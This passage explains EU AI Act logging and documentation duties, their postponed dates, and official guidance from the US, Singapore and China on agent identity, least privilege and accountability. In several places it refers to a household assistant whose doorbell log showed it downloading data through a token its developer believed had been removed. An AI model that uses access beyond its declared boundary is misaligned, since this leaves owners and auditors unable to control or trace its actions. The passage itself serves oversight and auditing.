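For high-risk systems, Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, and Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice a possible substantial modification, which includes an unplanned change to the intended purpose. An auditor can use the logs to decide whether an earlier assessment still applies.

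Article 12 prescribes specific log fields only for systems that use faces or other features to identify people at a distance. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The database entry records part of the system's reach.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised, and a list of tool calls doesn't show either. A court could read Article 12 more narrowly, but the argument is still sound advice for auditors, because a record of an approval is more useful if it also shows who approved the action and what they saw.

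These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, listed in Annex I

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The rules apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

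Robots covered by the EU's machinery law will have separate rules. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that law. These must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including the section that contains Article 12, and are due to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU also narrowed its explanation of a *safety component* to exclude AI that serves only convenience or user assistance. The household assistant would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it can unlock the front door. Its owner can still use the Act's list of documents as a guide to what to request from the developer.

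### Official guidance on agents' identity and access

The doorbell log was useful because it listed the assistant by name. If the assistant had used the owner's password, its downloads would have looked like the owner's. Official guidance on agents has started to address this problem, but most of it is not legally binding.

In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is examining how identification (which agent is making a request), authentication (how the agent can prove its identity) and authorization (what it may do) can apply to agents.

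The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls for developers to limit each agent's tools by least privilege and for organizations to track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each. An auditor can record this in two columns in the list of identities, one for the agent and one for the responsible person, and treat an empty cell as a finding.

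China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance recommends periodic reviews of permissions for open-source agents such as OpenClaw. The Cyberspace Administration of China has gone further and called for a central register where people could look up an agent's developer, interfaces and declared capabilities. Such a register would make the declared boundary easier to find, but it would not have shown the doorbell token, because the assistant's developer believed the app had removed it.
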